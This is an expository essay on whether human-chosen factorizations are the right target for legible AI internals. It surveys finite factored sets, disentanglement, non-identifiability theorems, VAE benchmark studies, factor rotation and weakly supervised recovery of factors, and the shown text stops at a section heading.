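# Whether a human-chosen factorization is the right target for legible AI internals

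## What does it mean to choose a factorization for a model's internals?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into long lists of numbers, called its representation of the input, and computes its output from them. Developers usually let training determine what these numbers mean. They choose the data, the architecture and the objective, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network until its outputs score well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The individual numbers that result seldom match anything a person would name.

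A designer can instead decide in advance what some of a model's internal variables must stand for. One number in an image model might represent colour and another size, while thousands of numbers in a language model might represent topics and styles. People could then read and change the model's intermediate results in familiar terms. But someone must first decide how to divide the domain into variables, and it is debatable whether the division people already use is the right one to impose.

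### Basic terms

A latent variable is one that we don't observe directly but that helps explain what we do observe. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) sets out the standard picture, in which an observation with many components X₁, …, X_d, such as the pixels of a photograph, arises from a much smaller number of latent variables S₁, …, S_n. A fixed map turns each setting of the latent variables into a different observation. A photograph of a ball on a table may have millions of pixels, but the lighting and the ball's position, size and colour account for most of what they show.

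Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, called such variables explanatory factors and argued that a good representation separates them, because what a learner finds out about one factor mostly carries over to many settings of the others. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates carries information about at most one factor. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) calls this property modularity and distinguishes it from two stronger requirements that researchers often add: that each factor occupy a single coordinate, and that the representation keep all the task-relevant information about the factors.

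Factors are identifiable if the data and stated assumptions leave only one answer, apart from differences that do not matter, such as whether size is listed before colour or measured in inches. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) describes this as recovering the factors "up to natural ambiguities". The assumptions often enter as inductive bias, which is anything in a learning method, other than the data, that makes it prefer some solutions. For example, a method may prefer variables that change slowly over time. Some such help is necessary because, as *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) notes, observational data alone is not enough to recover the causal variables behind raw inputs such as pixels.

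### Factorizations of a finite set

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) defines a factorization of a finite set using partitions. A partition splits a set into non-overlapping groups that together cover it. It works like a question about an unknown element, with the groups as the possible answers. A factorization of a set S is a collection of partitions, each with more than one group, such that for every way of choosing one group from each partition, exactly one element of S lies in all the chosen groups.

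"Exactly one" means that the answers to all the questions together identify a single element, and that every possible combination of answers corresponds to an element. The size of the set is therefore the product of the numbers of possible answers to each question.

The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has four factorizations. The trivial one is a single question with four answers, "which number is it?" Each of the others has two questions with two answers each, because 2 × 2 is the only other way to factor four, and each question must split the set evenly. There are three even splits: small {0, 1} against large {2, 3}, even {0, 2} against odd {1, 3}, and inner {1, 2} against outer {0, 3}. Any two of them make a factorization, which gives the other three.

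| Factors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Small/large and even/odd | small, even | small, odd | large, even | large, odd |
| Small/large and inner/outer | small, outer | small, inner | large, inner | large, outer |
| Even/odd and inner/outer | even, outer | odd, inner | even, inner | odd, outer |

The three splits together do not make a factorization, because three two-way splits give eight combinations and the set has only four elements. No element is small, even and inner, for example.

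Whether a representation is disentangled depends on which row of the table it is checked against. Suppose a network has one coordinate for small/large and one for even/odd. It is perfectly disentangled against the second row but not against the third, because changing either factor in the third row flips the even/odd coordinate. Moving from small to large while staying outer changes 0 to 3, and moving from outer to inner while staying small changes 0 to 1.

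Garrabrant gives a more familiar example of the same structure, a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. One could also describe the symbol with two words adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. "Bleen" means a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" means a green 0 or a blue 1. Colour and grue/bleen together identify the symbol just as well as colour and number do. Garrabrant nevertheless regards colour and number as the more primitive pair, and looks for the reason in probabilities. If colour and number come from separate random draws with uneven odds, they are statistically independent, while grue/bleen correlates with each of them. If both draws are fair coin flips, all three pairs are independent, and the probabilities give no reason to prefer one.

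Larger sets offer far more choice. Eight elements have 1,681 factorizations: the trivial one, 840 that combine a two-valued factor with a four-valued one, and 840 with three two-valued factors. These counts follow from the formula that Garrabrant (2021) gives in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. For three two-valued factors, there are 8! = 40,320 ways to place the eight elements in the cells of a 2 × 2 × 2 box. Swapping the two values of a factor or reordering the three factors doesn't change the factorization, so the count is 40,320 divided by 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 48, which is 840. Four yes/no attributes produce sixteen elements, which have 181,880,899,201 factorizations. By the same formula, more than 54 billion of these consist of four yes/no factors.

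Almost all of these factorizations would look contrived to a person, and nobody would propose them for a model. The count shows only that a bare list of cases does not single out one factorization, so a preference for one has to come from elsewhere, whether from probabilities, a purpose or habit.

### Variables as a starting point

Much work on cause and effect starts with variables that have already been chosen. Using Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference, researchers can often infer which variables influence which from their joint probability distribution. Garrabrant objects that this inference uses more than statistics, because someone has already divided the world into variables. In MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a talk, Garrabrant remarks that whoever supplies the variables has already done much of the inference. Starting from the wrong variables can lead to wrong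 conclusions even when the later reasoning is careful, as when a doctor misidentifies a symptom.

In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, the machine learning researchers Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) likewise observe that most work in causality presupposes the causal variables. They treat discovering those variables from low-level data as a central problem for AI. Pearl's variables may depend on one another, as smoking and lung cancer do, but Garrabrant's theory of inference requires the factors to be independent and everything else to be a function of them.

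### Where ordinary concepts are looser

The vocabularies people use to describe a domain rarely satisfy the definition. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes a library of more than 33,000 concepts that Guide Labs built to train its language model Steerling-8B. The concepts range from broad themes such as sports or politics to narrow topics such as dropout regularization in recurrent networks, a technique for training one type of neural network. A passage about that technique is also about machine learning, so no text covers the narrow topic without the broad one. The raw tags that the company distilled into the library overlap even more. One paragraph about a Pokémon game received "gaming", "mechanics", "video-games", "Pokemon" and "shiny-mechanics" for its main subject alone. Tone comes closer to being a factor, since a guide to the same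 game could be formal or sarcastic.

Some concepts depend on others by definition. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a gas, whose temperature is a function of the energies of its particles. The same energies cannot occur with a different temperature. In the paper's framework, a reworking of factored sets, temperature can therefore be a derived variable but not a factor alongside the energies.

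Correlation is a milder problem, because a factorization in the purely combinatorial sense requires only that every combination of factors be possible. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes only this, and compares factors to sliders that can be set separately. Altitude and temperature, the paper's example, can meet this condition even though high places tend to be cold, since warm plateaus and cold valleys exist.

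Bengio and colleagues' list of useful assumptions about the world includes both multiple explanatory factors and a hierarchy in which people define abstract concepts in terms of less abstract ones. Under Garrabrant's definition, the concepts in such a hierarchy cannot all be factors, because fixing the less abstract concepts also fixes any concept defined from them. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* describes dependent factors as a "relatively underexplored area". Much of the exact theory therefore covers a simpler case than the one a language model's designer faces, where the concepts form only a loose decomposition, with parts that overlap, depend on each other and leave things out.

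### Constraints on meaning and constraints on form

Post-hoc analysis applies tools to a finished model, while interpretability by design builds readable parts into the architecture and training. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, distinguish the two by causal role. A design counts as intrinsically interpretable if the model computes its output through the readable components, so that changing them changes the output. A probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a finished model's activations, does not guarantee this. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores the information it detects.

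Within interpretability by design, a semantic constraint requires particular variables to represent particular named concepts. Steerling-8B is a large example. Guide Labs cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, had a language model tag them, merged the tags into a concept library, and trained an annotator to label the full training corpus. Each concept had a name and a description before the model existed. Training penalizes the model when its concept variables disagree with the labels. The model scores each possible output word by adding the concepts' contributions to a residual, the part that bypasses the concepts. The design descends from concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then compute their output from them. Madsen and colleagues argue that without such labels a model "will default to whatever geometry minimizes the task loss".

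A structural constraint restricts the form of the computation and leaves its meaning open. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models about one weight in a thousand survived. Nobody told the models what any neuron should stand for. The researchers worked that out afterwards, at the cost of roughly a day's work for each of the three circuits they studied by hand. (A circuit is the part of a network that performs a given task.)

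One of these circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One internal channel is positive on both kinds of opening mark, and a second is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A person can easily read them as "is this a quotation mark?" and "which kind?". But the channels do not factorize the three cases (double, single, neither), so legibility does not require a factorization. The second question does not apply to the third case, and a set of three elements has only the trivial factorization.

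On the team's test tasks, the sparse models needed circuits about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Later work, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary dense models. The method has so far been limited to small models, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues report difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparsity is also an inductive bias towards variables that need few connections, which people may or may not have words for.

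### What "the right target" runs together

To call a set of variables the right target for a model's internals may be to make a claim about which variables the model computes with. That claim is causal, so intervention can test it. The OpenAI team froze every neuron outside a circuit at its average value, and the model could still do the task. When they removed the circuit and left the rest, performance collapsed. These results don't depend on what anyone calls the neurons. Madsen and colleagues also separate variables from their descriptions, defining a concept as a pair made up of a variable that the model computes with and a description that a person reads.

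Choosing a factorization also means choosing how fine the variables should be. Sixteen cases can be described exactly by one factor with sixteen values, two factors with four values each, or four factors with two values each. Similarly, a gas can be described by its temperature, which is useful for regulating a boiler, or by the energies of its particles, which are useful for studying molecular collisions. The choice depends on what the description is for, even when interventions confirm both levels.

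A variable may have exactly the effect that an explanation predicts and still carry the wrong label. Madsen and colleagues imagine a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender, so its contribution is calculated correctly but its description is incomplete. A real case comes from the sparse models, where one circuit decides how to close nested lists in Python. The researchers describe a channel in this circuit as holding "list depth", but it holds an average, over all the preceding text, of a signal that marks opening brackets. The average tracks depth well enough on short lists, but on long lists it shrinks and the model closes the brackets wrongly. The researchers predicted this failure from the mechanism, but the label alone would have hidden it.

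Names should also be tested separately, because plausible ones are easy to produce. Madsen and colleagues warn that a language model can write a fluent label for an incoherent group of documents, and a person can approve a label without asking whether they would have arrived at it themselves. Their study of the concept library therefore compares the machine's labels with labels that people produce.

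## Can data alone determine the right factors?

Real data show how often each case occurs as well as which cases exist. In Garrabrant's example of the coloured symbol, colour and number were the only independent pair when the odds were uneven. But for continuous factors such as size or brightness, a construction from the 1950s shows that a learner can't find the right factors just by looking for independent ones, however many unlabelled examples it has, unless it assumes something more.

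### Unmixing signals

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for separating mixed signals. For example, if several microphones in a room each record a different blend of the same voices, ICA tries to recover the voices from the recordings alone. In the linear version, each recording is a weighted sum of the sources, x = As, where x lists the recordings, s lists the sources and A is an unknown matrix of weights. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that the data determine the sources up to order, sign and scale if the sources are independent and at most one has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

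For example, suppose two independent sources are each uniform between −1 and 1, so that plotting one against the other fills a square. If a mixture rotates the square by 45 degrees, it stands on one corner, and an extreme value of one mixed signal forces the other to be near zero. The mixed signals therefore depend on each other, so a search for independent signals leads back to the original sources.

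Nonlinear ICA allows any smooth, invertible mixing function, x = f(s), which is closer to how lighting and position produce a photograph. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved that there are infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is not restricted, and showed how to construct families of them. They also found that restricting the function can make the solution nearly unique in two dimensions.

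The basic construction, which the statistician Georges Darmois published in 1952, uses percentiles. Take people's height and weight, which are correlated. Let z₁ be a person's height percentile, and let z₂ be the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, z₂ takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often, so knowing someone's height reveals nothing about it. The two numbers are independent, and together they fix the person's height and weight. With more variables, each new component is the percentile of one variable given all the earlier ones:

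zᵢ = P(Xᵢ ≤ xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

This recipe does not take into account how the data arose. Starting with weight instead of height gives a different pair of independent components. With photographs, the recipe makes the brightness of whichever pixel comes first a factor of its own, which Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) call "absurd" in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*. It even produces independent components when the true sources were dependent, as *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out. Independence is so easy to achieve that it cannot identify the sources. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) still describes this non-identifiability as fundamental unless there is additional structure.

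### Two normal factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) brought the problem to deep learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They asked whether a thoroughly mixed version of a given set of factors could produce the same data as the original set.

The simplest case has two independent factors with standard normal distributions, meaning an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose z₁ is the size of a disc and z₂ its brightness, with negative values for discs that are smaller or darker than average. Now define two new factors:

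u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees (and flips one of them, which makes no difference here). Large, bright discs have a high u₁, and large, dark discs have a high u₂. The density of the original pair is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on the distance from the origin. The rotation preserves that distance, since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², and it doesn't stretch or squeeze the plane. So u₁ and u₂ have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂, which means they are also independent standard normal variables.

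But changing one original factor changes both new ones. A disc with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1 has u = (1.41, 0). Increasing its size to z₁ = 2 without changing its brightness gives u = (2.12, 0.71). A representation with one coordinate for size and one for brightness is therefore perfectly disentangled when measured against the z factors but completely entangled when measured against the u factors.

The images cannot settle which pair is right. A decoder is the part of a model that turns latent variables into an observation. Suppose a decoder g draws each disc from its size and brightness, x = g(z₁, z₂). A matching decoder for the new factors is

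g̃(u₁, u₂) = g((u₁ + u₂)/√2, (u₁ − u₂)/√2)

It converts the new factors back into size and brightness, then draws as before. Given (2.12, 0.71), it recovers (2, 1) and draws the same disc that g draws from (2, 1). Because z and u have the same distribution, each disc is as likely under one model as under the other, so no number of images could be evidence for one over the other. This is the continuous counterpart of Garrabrant's two fair coin flips.

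### The general theorem

Under linear mixing, two uniform factors can be recovered from the data because their joint distribution is a square, which looks different from different directions. Two standard normal factors can't be recovered this way because their joint distribution looks the same from every direction. Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues shows that under nonlinear mixing, the data alone can't identify the uniform factors either.

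The theorem assumes two or more independent factors with a density, p(z) = p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). It makes no assumption about how the factors produce the data. Under these conditions, infinitely many invertible functions f map the range of z to itself and give new factors f(z) with the same joint distribution as z. For each of these functions, the derivative ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere for every i and j, so every new factor responds to a change in any old one.

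The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, using its cumulative distribution function P(zᵢ ≤ v). The result is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the factor's distribution was.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the resulting normal variables with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. They remain independent standard normal variables, but each now mixes all the original factors.
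4. Convert each rotated variable to its percentile, and then to the value at that percentile of the original factor's distribution.

Only the rotation mixes the factors, since the other steps treat each coordinate separately. There are infinitely many suitable rotations, so there are infinitely many functions f. Two factors that are uniform between 0 and 1 show the effect, using the same rotation as for the discs:

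| Stage | Starting case | After raising z₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original uniform factors | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.84, 0.50) |
| Normal values | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| After rotation | (0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| New uniform factors | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.76, 0.76) |

The new factors are again independent and uniform, but raising z₁ alone raises both. As with the discs, the decoder changes to g̃(u) = g(f⁻¹(u)), which undoes the mixing and then produces the same data. Any representation that is disentangled against z is therefore entangled against f(z), and the data alone give no basis for choosing between z and f(z). This holds even with infinite data, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

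Uneven odds helped with the coloured symbol because no relabelling turns an uneven coin into a fair one, but a continuous factor can be transformed to have any continuous distribution. The theorem does not cover discrete factors, such as shape, because they have no density. Still, when all the elements of a finite set are equally likely, the factors in every factorization of the set are independent, so independence does not help choose among them either.

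Accounts of the theorem's novelty differ in emphasis. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti call it "a slight variation" on Darmois. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the earlier work and see the novelty in explicitly constructing two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other.

### Twelve thousand models

The same team tested unsupervised methods in practice. Most methods at the time were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). In a VAE, an encoder compresses each image into a few latent variables and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. Training also pushes the latent variables to resemble independent standard normal variables, a distribution that rotation leaves unchanged. The best-known variant, β-VAE, strengthens this push. Other variants penalize statistical dependence between the latent variables.

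Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models by running six of these methods on seven image data sets, with six strengths of the added penalty and 50 random seeds for each combination. (The seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights.) The images were mostly synthetic and included simple shapes on plain backgrounds, shapes on patches of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, and three-dimensional scenes. Every model had the same architecture and ten latent variables. The researchers trained without labels and used the known factors only to score the finished models on six measures of disentanglement.

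The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed. With a good seed, a poor setting often scored higher than a good setting did with a bad seed.

This matters more because the researchers found no way to recognize the good runs without labels. Quantities available during training, such as reconstruction error, were not consistently related to disentanglement. The researchers also took the settings that scored best in one case and used them in another. They counted how often a model trained with those settings and a new seed did at least as well as a randomly selected model. A rate of about 50% would mean that choosing the settings this way had not helped.

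| Where the chosen settings were used | 2019 study | 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set, same measure | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Same data set, different measure | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Different data set, same measure | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different data set, different measure | 54.9% | 52.7% |

Settings transferred well only where labels were already available for the same data and measure, and even then they couldn't be used to tell good random seeds from bad ones.

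The study also tested whether disentanglement lets a learner learn a later task from fewer examples, as Bengio and colleagues' argument for separating factors suggests. For each model, the researchers trained classifiers to predict the true factors from the representation, then divided their accuracy after 100 examples by their accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The researchers warn against reading too much into this result because few of their models were well disentangled.

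### Revisions and later tests

These findings concern the methods of 2019. The team's longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation*, by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), added a data set of real images of a robotic arm, which brought the total to more than 14,000 models. The findings on seeds and model selection held, but the finding on sample efficiency weakened slightly. On one data set of three-dimensional scenes, more disentangled models helped one type of classifier learn from 100 examples. *A Sober Look* also cites work by van Steenkiste and colleagues, who found that disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed for abstract visual reasoning. It suggests that such benefits are more likely in tasks that depend on how a representation arranges its information.

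The revision also showed that whether a run counts as good depends on how disentanglement is defined. Two models that looked about equally disentangled scored 0.66 and 0.33 on the mutual information gap (MIG), which penalizes spreading one factor over several coordinates. On a measure that penalizes mixing several factors in one coordinate, the same two models scored 0.77 and 0.94, which reversed their order.

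Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) developed a way to choose models without labels, in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. They assumed that well-disentangled models resemble one another, while each entangled model is entangled in its own way. Their method compares models trained with different seeds and gives a high score when each coordinate of one model matches a single coordinate of another. They tested it on 5,400 models, most of them taken from the 2019 study. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 to 0.60 with label-based rankings, which had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other. The scores also predicted how efficiently a reinforcement learning agent learned from its experience. The method's best-ranked representation needed about 66% fewer steps than the worst to reach a 90% success rate.

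The method cannot identify a lone good model among bad ones, and it often favours models that capture only some of the factors. Three years later, *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) still described model selection without labels as an open problem.

Models can also agree on a factorization that a person would not choose. Duan and colleagues accept whichever factorization a type of model converges on, and consider this an advantage. They note that colour can be described by hue and saturation, by amounts of red, green and blue, or in several other equally valid systems. Label-based measures treat one of these as correct and give a lower score to a model that learns another.

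### From the theorem to trained networks

Theorem 1 covers every way of generating data from independent factors, but it compares models only by the data they produce. It does not imply that the entangled alternatives are equally simple, or that training is equally likely to find them.

A preference for simplicity helps more in some cases than in others. For two normal factors, the entangled decoder needs only one extra matrix multiplication, which a neural network can absorb into the weights of its first layer, so the entangled network need not be any larger. For uniform factors, the decoder must also undo a curved transformation before it generates any output, so a learner that favours simple functions might well avoid it. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. But this works only if the method's inductive bias favours certain solutions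 and the process that generated the data makes those solutions the true ones.

VAEs often separate the factors of standard benchmarks, even though their training objective appears to treat every rotation of the latent space alike. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) described it as unknown why the learned axes line up with human intuition. A year later, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius traced the alignment to a design choice made for convenience, which is to have the encoder add separate random noise to each latent variable. This breaks the symmetry between rotations, so training tends to line up each latent variable with one of the main directions in which the images vary, much as principal component analysis does in linear data. Moving a shape usually changes more pixels than resizing it, so position and size end up in different latent variables.

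If this explanation is right, changing how the images vary should spoil the alignment even when the factors stay the same. The same three researchers tested this in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021). They trained β-VAE repeatedly on a data set and picked one run that entangled the factors and one that separated them. They then trained another network to make small changes to each image, based on its factor values, so that the entangled description became easier to decode than the separated one.

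On Shapes3D, a set of simple three-dimensional scenes, these changes cut β-VAE's average MIG score from 0.60 to 0.09, close to the 0.06 of an ordinary autoencoder. With random noise of the same size, β-VAE scored 0.66. SlowVAE, which uses changes over time and was supposed to avoid the identifiability problem, fell from 0.53 to 0.13. A different kind of method that also uses time order did not drop, scoring 0.44 before and 0.47 after.

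Zietlow and colleagues designed the changes to mislead VAEs, so the experiment does not show that natural images would mislead them too. They leave open whether real data have the helpful structure of the benchmarks. A VAE recovers familiar factors when those factors line up with the main sources of variation in the pixels. A factor that matters greatly to people but changes few pixels, such as the direction of someone's gaze, may lack this advantage.

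## What extra assumptions make factors recoverable?

If many factorizations fit the data equally well, a learner needs an extra assumption to single one out, and researchers have proved that several very different assumptions can do this. Some are about the world, such as how the true factors vary. Some are about what an observer can record or do. Others express a designer's preference for one kind of description. A true assumption about the world leads every observer to the same factors, but assumptions of the other two kinds can lead different observers to different factors.

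### Factor rotation in psychology

Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Factor analysis explains the correlations between many test scores with a few underlying factors. Charles Spearman saw that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability. Louis Leon Thurstone explained the same kind of correlations with several abilities, such as verbal and numerical ability.

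The same correlations can support both views. Suppose, for example, that a battery has two verbal and two mathematical tests. A loading measures how strongly a test depends on a factor. The correlation between two tests is found by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products.

| | Verbal ability | Mathematical ability | General ability | Verbal versus mathematical leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
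| Each verbal test | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Each mathematical test | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.42 |

The first two columns give one description and the last two give another. Both imply a correlation of 0.68 between the two verbal tests and 0.32 between a verbal and a mathematical test. The second description is the first rotated by 45 degrees, like the rotated factors of the discs.

Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, recount the dispute that followed over rotating factors, which Spearman and many others opposed. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin proved that if the factors are normally distributed, every rotation fits equally well, which led the statistician Cosma Shalizi to ask "how on Earth can we interpret them?" To select a rotation, Thurstone looked for the one with the most loadings at or near zero, which he called simple structure.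 Analysts kept rotating because the results were easier to read, and textbooks that report the objection still recommend rotation for that reason.

Thurstone judged rotations by eye. He plotted the loadings on each pair of factors and looked for two "radial streaks" of points that he could line up with the axes. He wrote that when the points filled a circle evenly, no choice of axes would convince anyone "unless an interpretation can be found that seems right".

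Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, picks the rotation that makes the squared values in each column vary as much as possible, so that most are either large or close to zero. Rohe and Zeng show that this recovers real factors, up to order and sign, if the factors are independent and each has a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is higher for distributions with heavier tails.

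The two-factor case shows why the condition matters. Take two independent factors with mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis κ, and rotate them by an angle θ. The average fourth power of each new coordinate is

3 + (κ − 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

With the variances fixed, varimax chooses the angle that makes this largest. If κ is above 3, the best angle is 0, which leaves the original factors in place. If κ is 3, the angle makes no difference, as Anderson and Rubin found. If κ is below 3, the best angle is 45 degrees, which mixes the factors as thoroughly as possible. This happens with uniform factors, whose kurtosis is 1.8, though linear ICA can still recover them, as in the earlier example of the square. Researchers usually credit the general result to Pierre Comon's 1994 work.

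Rohe and Zeng also prove that any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. So when Thurstone looked for zeros, he was also checking whether the data could identify the rotation. In data recording which of 102,660 words appear in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, the streaks lined up with the axes after a varimax rotation. This makes sense if most articles have nothing to do with most topics. In *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, Han (2022) examines when the method still works if the kurtosis approaches 3 or the number of factors grows.

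So a rule that people adopted for readability can also rest on a fact about the world. In psychology, though, Thurstone wanted the zeros in the loadings, which depend partly on which tests a psychologist includes. A battery of word problems that all need both reading and arithmetic would have few zero loadings, whatever abilities people have.

### A recorded side variable

Under nonlinear mixing, non-normal sources are no longer enough to make the factors recoverable. One remedy is to record another variable with each observation, such as the time, a class label or an experimental condition. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the factors are independent of one another at every value of this variable, and that their distributions change enough between values.

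Suppose the discs from the earlier example come from two factories. In factory A, size and brightness are independent normal variables with variance 1, so the rotated factors are independent too. In factory B, the variance of size is 4, so the rotated factors have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and a correlation of 0.6. A learner that is given each disc's factory, and searches for factors that are independent in both, can reject the rotated pair.

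The side variable would not help if factory B made larger discs on average, with the same variances, because the rotated factors would still be independent in both factories. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the same is true of normal factors in general when only their averages change.

Their main theorem allows any mixing function that maps different settings of the factors to different observations. Each factor's distribution must belong to a standard family with k parameters, such as the mean and variance of a normal distribution. With n factors, the side variable must take at least nk + 1 suitably different values. Two normal factors whose means and variances both change would therefore need five. In most cases the learner then recovers the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. The rescaling can be nonlinear, so the learner might recover a disc's area instead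 of its radius.

In simulations with five sources and 40 time segments, the recovered factors had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three kinds of VAE that did not use the side variable failed. Khemakhem and colleagues later withdrew a claim that the theorem also covers discrete observations, because they found an error in the proof. The guarantee assumes unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* points out that it does not specify how many examples are enough.

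The factories differ whether or not anyone records it, but a learner can use the difference only if someone recorded which factory each disc came from. If someone had instead recorded a condition within which size and brightness were correlated, they could not use the theorem to recover those two factors.

### Pairs that share some factors

Between two nearby frames in a video of a robot arm, usually only some of the joints have moved. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) showed that such pairs can identify the factors even if nobody labels which ones changed. The theorem assumes independent continuous factors, a smooth and invertible mixing function, and a known number of changes per pair. With unlimited pairs, any model that fits them under these constraints recovers the true factors, up to order and a separate rescaling of each.

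If two discs differ only in brightness, both rotated coordinates change. A model that must represent the difference between the discs as a change in one coordinate therefore can't use the rotated coordinates.

The pairs must also vary in what they share. Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, consider pairs of images that show the same type of car from different viewpoints. There are two types of car, and every viewpoint is equally common. A model could measure the viewing angle clockwise for one type and anticlockwise for the other. This mirrored description fits the data perfectly, although everyone knows that only the viewpoint changed within each pair. Pairs that shared a viewpoint but differed in car type would expose it, because the mirrored angle would change along with the type. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues has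 a condition on shared factors that rules out data without such pairs. (It would not strictly cover the car example in any case, because the type of car is discrete.)

Locatello and colleagues concede that real data may not satisfy their assumptions. But when they trained more than 15,000 models on five data sets, using a simple rule to estimate which factors each pair shared, the models reliably learned disentangled representations. The researchers could also select good models without labels, which had not been possible with the unsupervised methods of 2019.

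Whether a pair shares any factors depends on the observer as well as the world. If a camera takes a picture every second, only one joint may move between pictures, but if it takes one every hour, everything may have changed.

### Actions and sparse effects

An agent can produce informative changes by acting. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues, 2018) proposes that an agent can control many factors separately. The method rewards an agent for learning ways of acting that each change one learned feature and disturb the others as little as possible. In a small grid world, the agent learned separate features for its horizontal and vertical position, even though the researchers had added a redundant action and a diagonal one. However, training was unstable and often found only some of the possible variations.

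Under this approach, the factors depend on what the agent can do. An agent that could move only diagonally would presumably learn diagonal axes, and an agent that could not change the lighting would have no reason to represent it as something it controls.

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026) require less control in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*. They assume that each action, or each factor's past value, directly affects only a few factors. The learner fits both the factors and a graph of these effects, keeping the graph as sparse as possible. An action may affect several factors at once, and the learner need not know which ones. But factors must not affect each other within a single time step.

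How much the learner recovers depends on the true graph. In one of the paper's examples, the learner sees only images and actions from a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball. Suppose the one available action moves only the robot, and nothing else helps separate the objects. A coordinate that mixed the tree's position with the robot's would respond to the action, so the learner must keep at least one coordinate for the tree that leaves out the robot. But the robot's coordinate responds to the action anyway, so it can still contain some of the tree's position. Lachapelle and colleagues call this partial disentanglement, and give a condition on the graph under which every factor separates completely.

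The assumption that effects are sparse is a claim about the world, and it is plausible for physical objects. When it holds, preferring the sparsest graph helps the learner find the true factors, but otherwise the same preference may lead the learner to a sparser description that is wrong.

### How factors change the data

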